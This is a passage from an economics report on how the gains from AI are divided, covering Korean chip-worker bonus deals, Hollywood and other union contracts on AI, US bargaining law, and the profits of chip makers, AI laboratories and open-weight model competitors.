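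SK Hynix tried to shift more risk onto its workers only a year after promising not to change its bonus rules for ten years. It wanted to pay well over half of the bonus in shares and to be able to adjust wages temporarily when it made a loss. The union objected that staff would bear the risk of a falling share price. A draft deal in August set the split at 40% cash and 60% shares. It also let the company postpone up to 3% of wages after a loss and repay them once business recovered (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 성과급 60% 자사주로…24일 조합원 찬반투표 '촉각'*).

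SK Hynix's production workers rejected the draft by 7,535 votes to 7,510. In September, 57.08% voted to accept a revised version, which kept the 10% pool and the absence of a ceiling but paid only half of the bonus in cash, instead of the promised cash bonus. Despite their strong position, the workers had been unable to hold the company to all the terms of a ten-year deal.

Shareholders have a more direct complaint, which is the cost. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, said Samsung's deal meant substantially higher labour costs, although paying in shares eased the immediate burden. Investors still seem to have preferred the deal to a strike. Samsung's shares rose nearly 8% the next morning, but the Korean market rose about as much, so the deal may explain only part of the rise.

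Suppliers' workers took no part in the negotiations. Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK Group, said that SK Hynix might have to change its bonuses if they harmed shareholders, suppliers or the wider industry. Samsung promised 5 trillion won over five years for supplier support, AI training, youth education and people in financial difficulty. That is 1 trillion won a year, compared with a bonus pool of perhaps 34 trillion. Suppliers' workers may also be essential to making memory, but they would have to strike against firms that earn far less than Samsung.

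### The court case and the 2027 talks

The Samsung Electronics Company Union asked the Suwon District Court to suspend the May deal, but the court refused on 23 June (권, 2026, *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*). The union had walked out of the joint bargaining team, so the court doubted that it still had a member's rights by the time of the vote. In August, the union complained to the regional labour commission that the largest union had failed in its duty to represent everyone fairly. If the commission finds discrimination, it could order a remedy, and the two sides might have to reopen the deal (강, 2026, *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*).

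A second challenge began in early December, when the National Samsung Electronics Union voted to reject the chip bonus and seek an injunction against its payment, due in early 2027. This union never left the bargaining team and did take part in the vote, so it hopes to avoid the problem that defeated the first case. The largest union replies that the others had authorised it to sign and that their negotiators joined in the agreement. The National Samsung Electronics Union's chip-division delegates all resigned in protest at its decision, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*.

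The talks for 2027 could start as early as 4 January. Samsung now has seven unions, and Korean law lets one of them bargain for everyone if it has more than half of the participating unions' total membership. Otherwise the unions must form a joint team. On 1 December, the largest union reported 53,595 members and the Samsung Electronics Company Union 31,235. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동*, expects the largest union to win the right to bargain alone. But the count may be very close. The National Samsung Electronics Union had 22,700 members in July, and if it still had that many, the largest union would be about 170 members short of half, even before counting the smaller unions. Chip workers leaving the National Samsung Electronics Union may already have closed that gap.

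## What union contracts on AI have won

Samsung's chip workers won a share of profits but no say over machines. Hyundai's union asked for a veto over robots and was promised information instead. Unions in the United States and Canada have bargained mainly for a say in how employers use AI. Their contracts contain control rights, which are rights to consent to, be consulted on or block a use of AI, and rights to money, which set what the employer owes when it uses AI.

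A control right can be worth a lot of money if the employer can't go ahead without the union's consent. The bookkeeping firm's AI system raised its income by $2 million a year, and staff got a quarter of that, or $5,000 each. If their contract had let them refuse the software, they could have held out for half, or $10,000 each. With only a right to be consulted, they could not have stopped the firm from installing it. Longshore workers on the US West Coast sold a control right in 1960, when their union gave up work rules that had slowed mechanisation and employers paid $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

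### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

Most American film and television writers belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), and actors belong to SAG-AFTRA. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which jointly represents the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118, partly over AI.

The Writers Guild won some control over how studios use AI. A studio must tell writers when material it gives them was generated by AI, and it can't make them use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). It also can't have AI write a first draft and then pay a writer only the lower fee for a rewrite. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) notes in its summary of the deal that the guild kept the ability to challenge the use of existing scripts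 to train AI.

Under the terms published by the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA (2023), producers need a performer's informed consent to make or use a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real performer. In most cases they must also pay for its use, including residuals, the fees performers get when a show runs again. The two rights work better together because consent gives actors something to sell, and a minimum price stops those who are short of work from selling it for almost nothing. Actors have much less protection against synthetic performers, the characters that AI generates without copying anyone, because producers only have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

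The union valued the deal at $1.014 billion over its term of about two years and eight months. The contract was worth $3.47 billion a year, so the gain was about 11%. Losing all of that income for 118 days would have cost members $1.1 billion, though some work was only postponed and old shows kept paying residuals. The studios had already offered a first pay increase of 5%, and the strike raised it to 7%. If the later raises would have been the same without the strike, the extra two points were worth only about $90 million over the term. The case for the strike therefore rests mostly on its other results, such as the AI terms and a new bonus for popular streaming shows.

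### Four-year contracts without a strike

In 2026 the writers, the actors and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) all settled without striking. Each accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one.

| | Writers | Actors | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in most minimum pay rates over the contract | 10.9% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Contract ends | 1 May 2030 | 30 June 2030 | 30 June 2030 |
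| Vote in favour | 90.4% | 91.4% | "Overwhelmingly", no figure given |
| Turnout | About 43% | 19.3% | No figure given |

The raises are smaller than in 2023, when the actors got 15.2% and the writers 13.0% over contracts about a year shorter. Longer contracts were the studios' top priority with all three guilds, because the 2023 strikes had cost them billions of dollars. The studios had asked the writers for a five-year contract, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026).

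The guilds were also in a poor position to strike. Fewer productions meant fewer jobs, and the writers' health fund was running short as its costs rose 13% a year. The contract gives the fund an extra $321 million, of which $280 million is new money from the studios (WGA 2026). Under the delay theory, members who have little work and may lose their health cover stand to lose a lot from delay. Members also seem to have been less engaged, since about 9,000 writers voted on the 2023 deal but only 4,738 on this one.

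The three contracts treat AI differently. The directors renewed a 2023 rule that a person must do their work. According to DGA (2026), they also won an employer-funded training programme and control over AI-generated footage. Studios must notify the guild if they license a director's work to train AI, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios*. Senior executives also promised to lobby for a federal tax incentive for filming. The studios can't grant this themselves, and if the lobbying succeeds, taxpayers will pay for it.

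The actors proposed making a synthetic performer cost as much as a person, according to Fortune (2026). The press called this the "Tilly tax", after the AI character Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused because they considered synthetic performers still hypothetical. They accepted restrictions on using them instead. Producers say they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show that value over a digital replica of a real actor as well as over an actor in person. If they break the rules, the union can take them to arbitration.

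The contract lets an arbitrator award damages above the actor's pay, but sets no figure. Such damages could make it unprofitable to use a synthetic performer. Suppose a role would pay a human $50,000, a synthetic performer costs $5,000, and the producer thinks there is an even chance of losing in arbitration. If damages were limited to the lost pay, the expected damages would be $25,000, and the producer would still come out $20,000 ahead on average. If damages were three times the pay, the expected damages would be $75,000, and the producer would lose $30,000 on average. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could upset a shooting schedule.

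Crabtree-Ireland thinks that uncertainty will itself deter studios. He told AFP that the clause fell short of a complete ban but was "a very strong disincentive" (*Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026). But the uncertainty may also encourage studios, because the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". An arbitrator would have to decide whether a cheaper film counts as a more valuable one. If it does, the rule gets weaker every time the technology gets cheaper. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some members have warned that the studios will face little constraint.

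Another clause protects the actors' ability to strike. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a ban on using a performer's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could have refused to work. Without the ban, studios could finish a film with replicas of the striking actors, which would lower their cost of delay, as an AI system that worked through a strike did in the earlier example. The ban does not cover synthetic performers.

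The ban's timing is also a weakness. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA told members it couldn't arbitrate claims that arose after the old contract ended. If the same happens in 2030, the union will lose arbitration, its main way of enforcing the AI rules, at about the time it regains the right to strike.

### A right to discuss

The main new AI clause in the writers' memorandum (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts to train AI. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet with it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The actors have nearly the same clause for their performances.

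Suppose a studio licenses its scripts to an AI company for $100 million. Under the clause as written, the studio keeps the $100 million even if its meeting with the guild ends without agreement, so the guild has nothing to withhold and the writers could get nothing. If the licence needed the guild's consent, a failed meeting would leave the studio with nothing, so the whole $100 million would be open to bargaining. The writers would then get $50 million with an even split, or $10 million with the bargaining weight of 0.1 that studies find for ordinary employees.

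A strike threat could change that, but the writers' contract runs until May 2030 and the actors' until the end of June that year. A studio that signs a licence in 2026 will have been paid long before then, and the AI company will have finished its training. The guilds can ask for a share of later licences in 2030, but the most valuable material may already have been licensed.

The clause also applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for the licence and the public can buy or use the AI system. A studio that trains its own model for its own productions does not have to give notice. A studio that passed scripts to its parent company would not have to either, which matters because Amazon owns both a studio and an AI business.

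Notice still has some value. A guild that knows what an AI company paid can base its demand in 2030 on a real price. It can also publicise the deal or use the information in a legal challenge, although studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. The clause leaves intact the guild's rights under labour law, including its right to request information. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the actors' negotiations over synthetic performers could lay the groundwork for firmer terms in the next contract. Studios that want good relations might also pay something voluntarily, though no guild has announced such a payment.

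### The fixed price in commercials

Actors in advertisements have a contract that sets a price for using digital replicas of them. They negotiate with a committee of advertisers and agencies, and the two sides agreed on terms in April 2025 without a strike. According to the employers' summary, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), a producer that uses a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person pays 1.5 times the minimum fee for a filming session, plus the same fees for showing the advertisement as if the performer had been there.

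Suppose the session fee is $800. A year of streaming use pays a principal performer $10,000, according to SAG-AFTRA's questions and answers (2025), and the session fee counts towards that, so a performer who comes to the studio gets $10,000 in total. A replica's session costs $1,200, of which only $800 counts towards use, so the total is $10,400. The advertiser saves on the studio day and the travel but pays the performer 4% more, so it can't use the replica to cut the performer's fee.

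The same price applies to a synthetic performer if at least one human has a principal role on camera in the same advertisement. If every performer is synthetic, the producer and the union only have to negotiate in good faith about a payment, "if any", into the pension and health plans. The contract may therefore discourage advertisers from replacing one actor but encourage them to replace the whole cast to avoid the price. This will matter more as fully synthetic advertisements improve.

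| Clause | Kind of right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a digital replica | Control | The producer can't use it |
| Fee for a replica in a commercial | Money | The producer owes the fixed fee |
| Synthetic performer beside a human in a commercial | Money | The producer owes the fixed fee |
| Commercial with only synthetic performers | Money, with no amount set | They keep negotiating |
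| Synthetic performer in a film or series | Control | An arbitrator decides |
| Licence to train AI on scripts or performances | Control, limited to notice and discussion | The studio goes ahead |

The commercials contract is also stronger on training because it bars companies from training AI on performers' data without consent, which gives the performers' side a permission it can sell. Members approved the deal with 96.9% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025), which values it at $218.4 million in new earnings and benefits over three years, compared with $120 million for the 2022 deal. Those figures include ordinary raises, and the union hasn't said how much comes from the AI terms.

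Advertisers may have been more willing than film studios to accept a fixed price for synthetic performers because they had less to lose. Performers' fees can be a small part of the cost of a national campaign, and a settled price saves advertisers from lawsuits over likenesses. For studios, such a price would have limited one of the main ways they hope AI will cut costs.

### Hospitals, film crews and ports

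Outside entertainment, the largest deal about the use of AI is at Kaiser Permanente, a US health care company. In August 2025 it agreed on a contract article about AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. In the article, *AI and Technology* (2025), the two sides commit to telling staff promptly about technology that affects their work, and describe human touch and compassion as essential to good care.

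*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) examines how Kaiser Permanente and its unions reached their deal. Workers have input at every stage, from choosing which problems AI should solve to designing the tools and training staff. This input is a control right, but a much weaker one than a right to consent. A small group of senior people sets the strategy, while thousands of teams on the wards suggest uses, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026).

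Kaiser gained from the arrangement too, because front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. A clause that makes staff more willing to use AI increases the total gains as well as affecting how they are divided, which may explain why Kaiser agreed to it early. Pay was much harder to settle. The company paused national bargaining in December 2025, as the Alliance of Health Care Unions complained in *We will not be divided! It’s time for a fair contract!*. Kaiser Permanente (2026) did not announce that staff had ratified 52 local contracts until April 2026, nearly eight months after the AI article.

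Film crews in British Columbia have a similar right. Their union, Local 891 of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees, represents about 10,000 people. Employers must consult it before they introduce an AI tool, and workers aren't liable if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. This protection leaves the cost of a bad tool with the employer that chose it, though it gives workers neither a control right nor a right to a payment.

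Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have the strongest limits on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and signed a six-year contract early in 2025. The contract bars fully automated equipment and lets port employers bring in partly automated machinery only with agreed staffing. It also raises pay by 61.5% over its term, or about 8.3% a year, compared with 3% for the actors.

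Leverage explains much of the difference. Ships can't easily unload elsewhere if every port from Maine to Texas closes, so a strike quickly hurts importers, factories and the government. The dockworkers are a bottleneck, like the Korean chip workers. Their previous contract also dated from before the inflation of 2021–22, so part of the raise made up for lost purchasing power. Their limits on automation may make cargo handling slower and more expensive for everyone else. The limits expire in 2030, as do Hollywood's AI rules.

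Many AI clauses for office and service workers deal with monitoring and with software that sets schedules or evaluates performance. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveys unionised workers about their experience of such clauses. A survey like this is a good way to find out whether managers follow the clauses, but it can't show whether the clauses raised pay or saved jobs, which would require a comparison with similar workplaces without them.

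### Refusals in Canada

Many employers won't discuss AI clauses at all. Unions in British Columbia have reported such refusals in negotiations for longshore workers, health care staff and teachers (Phan Nay, 2026, *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*). The teachers' union asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and its representative said the employer wouldn't even talk about it.

The faculty and staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, which has 1,800 members, made three proposals on AI in talks that began in October 2025. It asked to extend the contract's article on technological change to AI, to set up a joint committee, and to require disclosure of AI surveillance and human review of any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, a vice-president of the institute, replied that AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The union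 wasn't persuaded, but it dropped the proposals because AI wasn't its top priority. The two sides ratified a contract in May 2026.

The pace of change is a good reason to leave detailed rules about particular tools out of a contract, but not to refuse a committee or human review of dismissals, because neither depends on how the software works. A clause letting either side reopen the subject every year would also help the contract keep up with change. Crystal Braunwarth of Local 891, who co-chairs the AI committee of the province's labour federation, says her union's wording, which dates from 2023 contracts, still holds up but needs revising. An employer that waits keeps its options open, and if AI improves quickly, the union will have less leverage at the next negotiation.

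Ontario's hospital workers can't strike, so an arbitration board settles the terms when talks fail. In 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked a board for a clause requiring hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The board refused because it considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to include AI. Its award of 17 August covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

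The ruling was only a partial defeat for the union, which can now cite it if a hospital claims that the old article doesn't apply to AI. But the old article doesn't require notice of every planned use of AI. Arbitrators in Ontario try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to if they had been free to strike, so each employer elsewhere that refuses an AI clause makes it harder for hospital workers to get one from an arbitration board.

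### What American employers must bargain over

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers with unionized staff to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but it doesn't require them to reach an agreement. If talks reach a real deadlock after the contract has expired, the employer can impose its last offer, and the union can strike.

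US employers must normally bargain with unions before using AI in ways that directly change working conditions, such as monitoring staff, setting their schedules or deciding whom to discipline. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, ruled that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras at work, a close parallel to AI surveillance. Employers don't have to bargain over what to sell or whether to build AI into a product.

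It is less clear whether US employers have to bargain over the decision to replace staff with AI. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor, partly because the company wanted to cut labour costs and a union can offer savings. In 1981 it held that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons. Replacing 20 bookkeepers with software to save money looks more like the first case, while dropping bookkeeping altogether looks more like the second. Even when the decision is exempt, the employer has to bargain over its effects, such as severance pay and retraining.

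Under the reasoning in the 1964 case, the duty to bargain gives workers a chance to match the cost of the contractor or the machine, which usually means accepting less. The duty therefore helps workers most when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. A union may also have given up its right to bargain over technology by signing a broad management-rights clause, and it has usually promised not to strike during the contract.

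The duty to bargain helps only people who have a union. In 2024, 9.9% of US employees belonged to a union, and only 5.9% in the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Bookkeepers, programmers and customer-support staff do some of the work that AI can most easily do, and few of them have a union contract that could include an AI clause. Private employers whose workers have no union can introduce AI without telling anyone.

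### Bargaining for a whole industry

Supporters of unions want to change the law so that more workers can bargain. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (30 November 2026), Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them win protection. They recommend bills such as the PRO Act, which would fine employers for breaking labour law and ban them from permanently replacing strikers. Congress has considered versions of the act since 2019 but has not passed one. It is unclear whether the ban on permanent replacement would cover replacing strikers with software.

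Sectoral bargaining goes further by having a union or a board negotiate minimum terms for every employer in an industry, including those whose staff never voted for a union. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has long supported it, and in 2015 the Roosevelt Institute, also left-leaning, published a plan for bargaining and striking across several employers. Austria's system of collective agreements is close to this. Hollywood is the nearest American example, since the studios negotiate together and a rule on replicas binds them all.

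The main argument for binding every employer in an industry is that generous employers would no longer be at a disadvantage. A bookkeeping firm that alone agreed to pay into a fund for every job it automated could lose clients to its rivals, but not if every bookkeeping firm in the country had to pay. Workers could also stop competing against each other, which, as in the earlier examples, is worth most when they can easily do one another's jobs.

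Employers object that one set of terms can't suit both a large company in New York and a small firm in a poor rural area, and that it would bind workers and owners who never chose to take part. They also expect higher prices and fewer jobs. Evidence from California is mixed. In April 2024 the state raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour and set up a council with power to raise it further. Economists at Berkeley found no job losses, while another group estimated that the increase eliminated about 18,000 jobs.

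AI creates a problem that fast food doesn't have, because an industry agreement binds the employers in the industry but may not cover a software company that sells bookkeeping directly to clients. If the agreement makes human bookkeepers more expensive, clients have more reason to buy the software. Sectoral bargaining can stop employers from undercutting each other, but it can't give workers leverage over a software company that doesn't employ them. The government would have to impose any levy on the software.

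### How much money has moved

These contracts have moved very little of the gain from AI to workers so far. The largest sum is the actors' $1.014 billion, most of which came from ordinary raises, benefits and streaming bonuses. It works out to about $6,300 for each of 160,000 members over the whole contract. One year's bonus pool for Samsung's chip staff could be more than 20 times the actors' total. None of the 2026 Hollywood agreements includes a published figure for AI.

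There has also been little for writers and actors to share in, because AI hasn't yet given the studios that hire them profits like those of the memory-chip makers. Their contract clauses mainly protect income they already have. If the rules on replicas and synthetic performers stopped studios from replacing even 5% of actors' film and television work, they would protect about $170 million a year at the 2023 value of the contract. That money would not show up as a gain, and nobody can tell yet whether studios would have replaced that much work.

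Contract protections against AI weaken as AI improves, because contracts expire and unions must renegotiate them when AI is a better substitute for their members' work. The contracts of the writers, actors, directors and East Coast dockworkers all expire between May and September 2030. Before then, a studio's first notice of a paid training licence or an arbitrator's first award over a synthetic performer could show how much the Hollywood clauses are worth.

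## Which owners of capital keep the gains

The companies that supply AI bargain with one another over how to divide what users pay, while unions and employers bargain over how to use it.

### The path of one dollar

Suppose a law firm pays $1 for an AI research tool. The application firm that sells the tool pays a laboratory for access to its model. The laboratory rents compute from a cloud company, which buys processors from a chip designer. The chip designer pays a chip maker to manufacture them and buys memory to go with them. The cloud company also buys memory directly for its servers.

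| Firm | Receives (cents) | Pays to suppliers in the chain | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Laboratory | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Cloud company | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Chip designer | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Chip maker | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Memory maker | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Most of the amounts in the table are hypothetical, and the real split varies between products. The chip designer's row uses the actual margins of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. It spent about $29 billion on making what it sold and $9.2 billion on research, staff and other running costs, which left an operating profit of $77.5 billion. At that rate, about 13 of the chip designer's 20 cents are profit.

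The other firms must also pay for staff, electricity and buildings out of their remainders. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by a philosopher and a law professor, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at just over $13 billion and the cost of running its models for users at perhaps $5 billion, or about 40 cents per dollar of revenue. The leading laboratories still lose money, which the paper attributes mainly to heavy spending on research and growth.

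Cloud companies pay for processors when they buy them and recover the money from customers over several years. NVIDIA's profits therefore depend on what investors expect users to pay later. If users pay less than expected, the cloud companies, the laboratories and their lenders bear the loss, and NVIDIA keeps what it has already earned.

Memory makers now earn profits on a similar scale to NVIDIA's. Samsung's chip division made a profit of about $59 billion in the second quarter, at the May exchange rate, while NVIDIA made $63.7 billion in the three months to late July. NVIDIA spent only about $24 billion making all its products in that period, so most of Samsung's profit must have come from other customers, such as cloud companies and makers of phones and computers.

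### How a shortage moves profit

Suppose memory makers can produce 1,000 units a month at a cost of $10 each. AI companies want 800 units and would pay up to $100 for each, while phone makers want 700 and would pay up to $25. The phone makers compete for the remaining 200 units, which drives the price for everyone to $25. Memory makers earn $15 a unit, and AI companies gain $75 on each unit they buy.

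Now suppose demand from AI companies grows to 1,200 units. They compete for too few units, so the price rises to $100 and the phone makers get nothing. The memory makers' profit rises from $15,000 to $90,000 a month without any threats or improvement in the memory, and the AI companies' gain disappears. If new factories raised production to 1,500 units, the price would drop back to $25. At 2,000 units, competition between the memory makers would push it down towards $10.

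Long contracts reduce such swings. By August 2026 NVIDIA had committed to buying $160 billion of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Its supply commitments of all kinds then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is about ten times what NVIDIA expects to spend on production in the following quarter. These commitments secure its supply, but NVIDIA would still have to pay if demand for AI chips fell.

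NVIDIA also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. On forecast quarterly sales of $130 billion, this would move roughly $4 billion from NVIDIA to its suppliers. Expensive memory is a likely reason, but NVIDIA has just started shipping a new generation of processors, and new products often cost more to make at first.

When several firms sell similar products, buyers get more of the gain. OpenAI first charged $10 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers fed into its o3 model, but in August 2025 it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. Firms that use AI don't always pass their savings on to customers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* that the profit margins of US companies outside finance were close to their highest since the Second World War in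 the second quarter of 2026, because firms had raised prices while their costs barely moved. That figure covers companies across the economy, so AI may have had little to do with it.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented chips. This gives buyers an outside option when they deal with a laboratory selling access to a closed model. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a buyer when the best closed model does it and $8 when an open one does, and the compute costs $1 either way. The buyer can gain $7 by using the open model, so the laboratory can charge at most $3. For a task that only the closed model can do, the laboratory can charge almost $10. Once the open model does the task equally well, competition pushes the price towards $1.

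A laboratory therefore makes most of its profit on tasks that open models can't yet do, so its profit depends heavily on the length of its lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

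The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. Raschka's measure also leaves out laboratories' unreleased models. But if the lead is only three months, a laboratory that spent $1 billion on training a model would need to earn about $330 million a month from it to recover the investment before open models caught up.

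Buyers still pay extra for the best models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two scored 55 and 58 on one widely used index. A small difference in score can matter a lot if it decides whether a long task succeeds. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open ones make older tasks cheap.

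A law firm that switches to an open model stops paying the laboratory but still pays for chips and electricity. Companies that sell compute therefore have a reason to support open models, since cheaper AI brings them more customers. This may help explain why Amazon, a large cloud company, released Ergo, and why NVIDIA agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

### What a single supplier could charge

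The outcome is very different for a country with only one source of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) works out how a foreign monopolist would set prices there. The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and a fixed access fee for each firm.

Suppose a firm prepares accounts by hand for $60 a set, paying $30 to an accountant and $30 to clerks. AI can replace the clerks but not the accountant. Once other firms switch to AI, displaced clerks accept lower pay, and the clerks' work on each set costs only $24. A firm that refuses AI can then prepare a set for $54. A firm that uses AI pays the accountant $30 plus the AI usage fee, so it won't accept a fee above $24 a set.

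This limit, which Athey and Scott Morton call the adoption frontier, depends on the displaced workers' outside options. If clerks could find better jobs elsewhere, they would cost more to employ, and the monopolist could charge more for the AI that replaces them. A retraining programme might therefore help the clerks and raise the price of AI.

An access fee lowers the highest possible usage fee, because a firm that refuses AI avoids the access fee and can survive with higher costs per set. Suppose each firm has other fixed costs of $100,000 a year, and a firm that charges 1% more than its rivals loses 2% of its sales. If wages stay the same, the limit is:

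highest usage fee = $54 × 100,000 ÷ (100,000 + access fee) − $30

| Access fee per year | Highest usage fee per set of accounts |
|---|---|
| $0 | $24 |
| $20,000 | $15 |
| $35,000 | $10 |
| $80,000 | $0 |

If the government capped the usage fee at $10, the monopolist could introduce an access fee of $35,000, and firms would be just as close to giving up AI as before. Accounts would be cheaper, but higher fixed costs would reduce the number of firms by about a quarter. In the model, wages and incomes would be unchanged and the loss of choice would exactly offset the lower price, so customers would gain nothing from the cap. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to regulate both fees.

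At the $24 fee, a set of accounts prepared with AI costs $54, the same as one prepared by hand at the clerks' reduced pay. Customers pay less than before only because the clerks earn less, and the monopolist keeps everything the technology saves. If competing suppliers cut the fee to, say, $2 for compute, a set would cost $32.

The fees also leave the country. A firm that prepared 1,850 sets a year would pay the foreign supplier about $44,000, money that used to go to local clerks, who spent some of it locally. A slightly higher fee wouldn't bring the clerks' jobs back, because each firm either uses AI or doesn't, and would pay more until the fee crossed the limit.

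Athey and Scott Morton didn't estimate their model from data, and its single supplier is an extreme case. An open AI model that could prepare the accounts would keep the fee close to the cost of compute. But a supplier may be able to charge more over time, because going back becomes more expensive once firms have dismissed their clerks and forgotten how to work without AI.

### Whether market power will last

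Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each extra user costs little, so the biggest supplier can spread the training cost over the most users. It may also collect more user data, improve its model and attract more users. The LPE Project, a law and political economy site, has published a related concern that cloud companies could favour their own models and applications over those of rivals that depend on their computers.

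Goldstein and Salib reply that a company just behind the leaders needs far less money than the leaders do. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of the research behind V3, but other companies can now use DeepSeek's methods. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. They argue that the railways would have been a much less harmful monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

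They also doubt that user data can protect the leader. Laboratories now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so well-designed problems matter more than having many users. Google invented the design behind today's language models in 2017 and had far more money and computers than anyone else in the field, yet two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook it. Barnett (2026) likewise sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage, because large technology companies compete with one another at several points in the supply chain.

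Open models have since stayed only a short time behind the leading models, which supports Goldstein and Salib on today's market. Their argument is weaker as a forecast, because it depends on companies continuing to give away models that cost more and more to train. It would also fail if a laboratory could use its private models to speed up its research so much that competitors could not keep up.

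Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which world output reaches $672 trillion and four AI companies each have $10 trillion of revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as a grocery store's, so each makes $100 billion a year and almost all the benefit goes to others. But at its latest quarterly rate, NVIDIA already makes about $300 billion of profit a year. Goldstein and Salib accept that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models, and that a chip or cloud company could take the gains instead. High margins in chips are attracting rivals, including AMD, Intel and Google, but designing a competitive chip takes longer than copying a model.

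### Who owns the shares

In the United States, the top 20% of earners hold 87% of the shares that households own directly or through mutual funds, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by Lichtenberg. Their holdings are worth $49.8 trillion, six times what they earn from work in a year. The bottom 40% own $1.7 trillion, slightly less than a year of their pay.

Morgan Stanley calculates that a household in the top group needs its portfolio to rise by only 4% to make up for a 1% fall in pay. That rise equals about 24% of a year's pay, enough to replace the lost pay for 24 years. By the same arithmetic, the bottom 40% would need their shares to rise by about 25%. That figure is an average, and many of these households own no shares, so rising share prices would not compensate them.

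The people losing pay often don't own shares. In another study that Lichtenberg describes, economists at the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations and found that real pay grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in those most exposed to AI. The slowdown was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, at 10.7 points, and the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. People over 55 hold 79% of the shares, so young workers who can't find a first job have few shares to fall back on.

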